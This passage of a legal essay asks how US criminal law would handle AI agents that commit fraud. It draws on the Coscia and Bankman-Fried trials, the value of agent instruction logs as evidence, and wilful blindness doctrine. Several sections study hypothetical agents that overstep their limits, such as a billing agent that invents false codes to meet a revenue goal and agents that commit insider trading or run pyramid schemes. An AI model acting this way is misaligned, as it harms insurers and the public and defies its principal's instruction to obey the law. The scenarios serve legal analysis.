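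Another witness, the FTX developer Adam Yedidia, testified with immunity. In the summer of 2022 he had learned that Alameda owed FTX about $8 billion, and he asked Bankman-Fried about it beside a padel court. Yedidia said Bankman-Fried answered that they had been "bulletproof" the year before but no longer were. This was evidence that Bankman-Fried knew about the debt months before the collapse. Some of the company's written discussions no longer existed because Bankman-Fried had encouraged colleagues to use auto-deleting messages.

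The jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried in November 2023. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and called the evidence "robust", according to Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried's bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026) reports that the court also found he had falsified business records to conceal transactions.

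| | Coscia | Bankman-Fried |
|---|---|---|
| What the records proved alone | His large orders almost never traded, and the programs cancelled them to keep it that way | Alameda had secret privileges, and FTX published false figures |
| What only the insiders added | He had asked for a decoy to pump the market | He had ordered the changes, chosen the misleading balance sheet and discussed the debt |
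| What a log of instructions to an AI agent would have supplied | His request word for word, and the purpose if he stated it | His orders about the code and balance sheets, but not the padel court conversation |

On some points, a log would have been better evidence than the insiders' testimony. Park testified four years after the events, and the jury had to trust his memory of two short phrases. A log would have preserved the whole request, including any part that helped Coscia, and recorded the time to the second. The match between FTX's code change and Bankman-Fried's tweet was persuasive because both had dates, whereas Yedidia could place his conversation only in June or July.

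Defence lawyers would also have lost one of their main arguments. Ellison, Wang and Singh were all hoping for lower sentences when they testified, and the lawyers made sure that the jury knew it. Ellison later received two years in prison, and Wang and Singh served no time. A plea deal in 2022 could not have influenced a log from 2019. Bankman-Fried's lawyers would have had to argue that someone else used his account or that the log was incomplete. It might well have been incomplete, because he liked to use disappearing messages.

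### A lawful goal and illegal means

In both trials, prosecutors said that the principal had ordered the illegal conduct. The case is harder to prove if the owner of the billing firm asks the agent only to raise revenue per visit to the regional average, and the agent uses false codes without being told to.

Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, describe a scenario in which a struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent concludes that the hospital needs more money and starts inflating its bills. Healthcare fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and no human at the hospital did. Managers may have been negligent, but that is not enough. The hospital might also avoid conviction, because a company's criminal intent normally has to come from specific employees.

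Krook identifies the same gap in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. In one example, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and it commits insider trading or sets up a pyramid scheme. The user never intended a crime, the law doesn't treat the agent as capable of committing one, and any people the agent hires for separate tasks may not know what they are helping with.

If the owner of an AI agent knows what it is doing, prosecutors don't need to prove that the agent intended anything. Under 18 U.S.C. 2(b), a person who willfully causes someone else to carry out a criminal act is as guilty as if they had done it personally, even if the other person is innocent. A court would probably apply the same principle to an owner who uses software. It is harder to establish when the owner learned what the agent was doing, but a log can be very good evidence of that.

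Suppose the owner sets the revenue goal on March 2, and the agent starts using false codes a week later. On June 3 the daily report includes a warning that the notes support lower codes, and login records show that the owner opened it. If the owner does nothing and the firm keeps collecting the money, prosecutors could argue that the owner knew about every false claim from June 3 onwards, though their case for the earlier claims would be weak. If the warning had instead come from a clerk who remembered giving it "sometime that summer", it would be much less clear which claims the owner knew about.

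#### An owner who avoids finding out

Suppose the owner instead reads only the first line of the report, then switches the reports off. American law treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court set two conditions for this wilful blindness. The defendant must believe it is highly probable that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness is not enough, nor is merely ignoring a known risk.

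The log would show that the owner switched off the reports and how long after the warning. It would be weaker evidence of what the owner believed. Switching them off four minutes after a warning looks suspicious, but an owner who gets forty automated reports a day may switch them all off without reading any. A message such as "stop sending me coding problems, just hit the number" would help prosecutors a great deal, as would testimony from a clerk who had heard the owner say, "I don't want to know how it does it."

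The owner would probably claim good faith. In the Seventh Circuit, that defence depends heavily on the trial judge. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* explains that after *United States v. Smith* (2025), a fraud defendant has effectively no way to appeal a judge's refusal to give the jury a separate good-faith instruction.

Reruns could also help show what the owner expected, but only indirectly. If the agent chose false codes in 90 of 100 runs when it received the revenue goal, an expert could testify that the goal predictably led to fraud, but that would not prove that the owner had predicted the fraud. The case would be much stronger against an owner who had run such tests before choosing the agent, because the results would show what the owner had expected.

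#### No clerk to charge

If a clerk responded to the revenue goal by inventing visits, the clerk would have committed a crime, and the company could be liable because its employee had acted for its benefit. Prosecutors could charge the clerk and then offer a deal for testimony about what the owner meant. If an AI agent invents the visits instead, prosecutors have no guilty employee to convict, and they lose their usual way of building a case against the owner.

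Peterson and Nolette, who defend companies against government investigations, expect prosecutors to rely more on civil law in the meantime. When the federal government is the victim, the False Claims Act allows triple damages, and its definition of knowledge includes reckless disregard of the truth. A private insurer could sue the billing firm for its money back without proving that the owner knew anything. Criminal law is also broader in some other countries. In Germany, a person who recognises that a claim may be false and accepts that possibility can have the intent needed for most elements of fraud.

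Legislatures could lower the American standard to negligence, or remove the need to prove a state of mind for some offences. US food and drug law already allows misdemeanour convictions of responsible company officers who did not know about a violation. Under such a rule, the insurer's claims file and Ames's visit notes might be enough to convict the owner without a clerk's testimony or a log. The rule would also expose an honest owner to prosecution for an agent's mistake that the owner should have caught.
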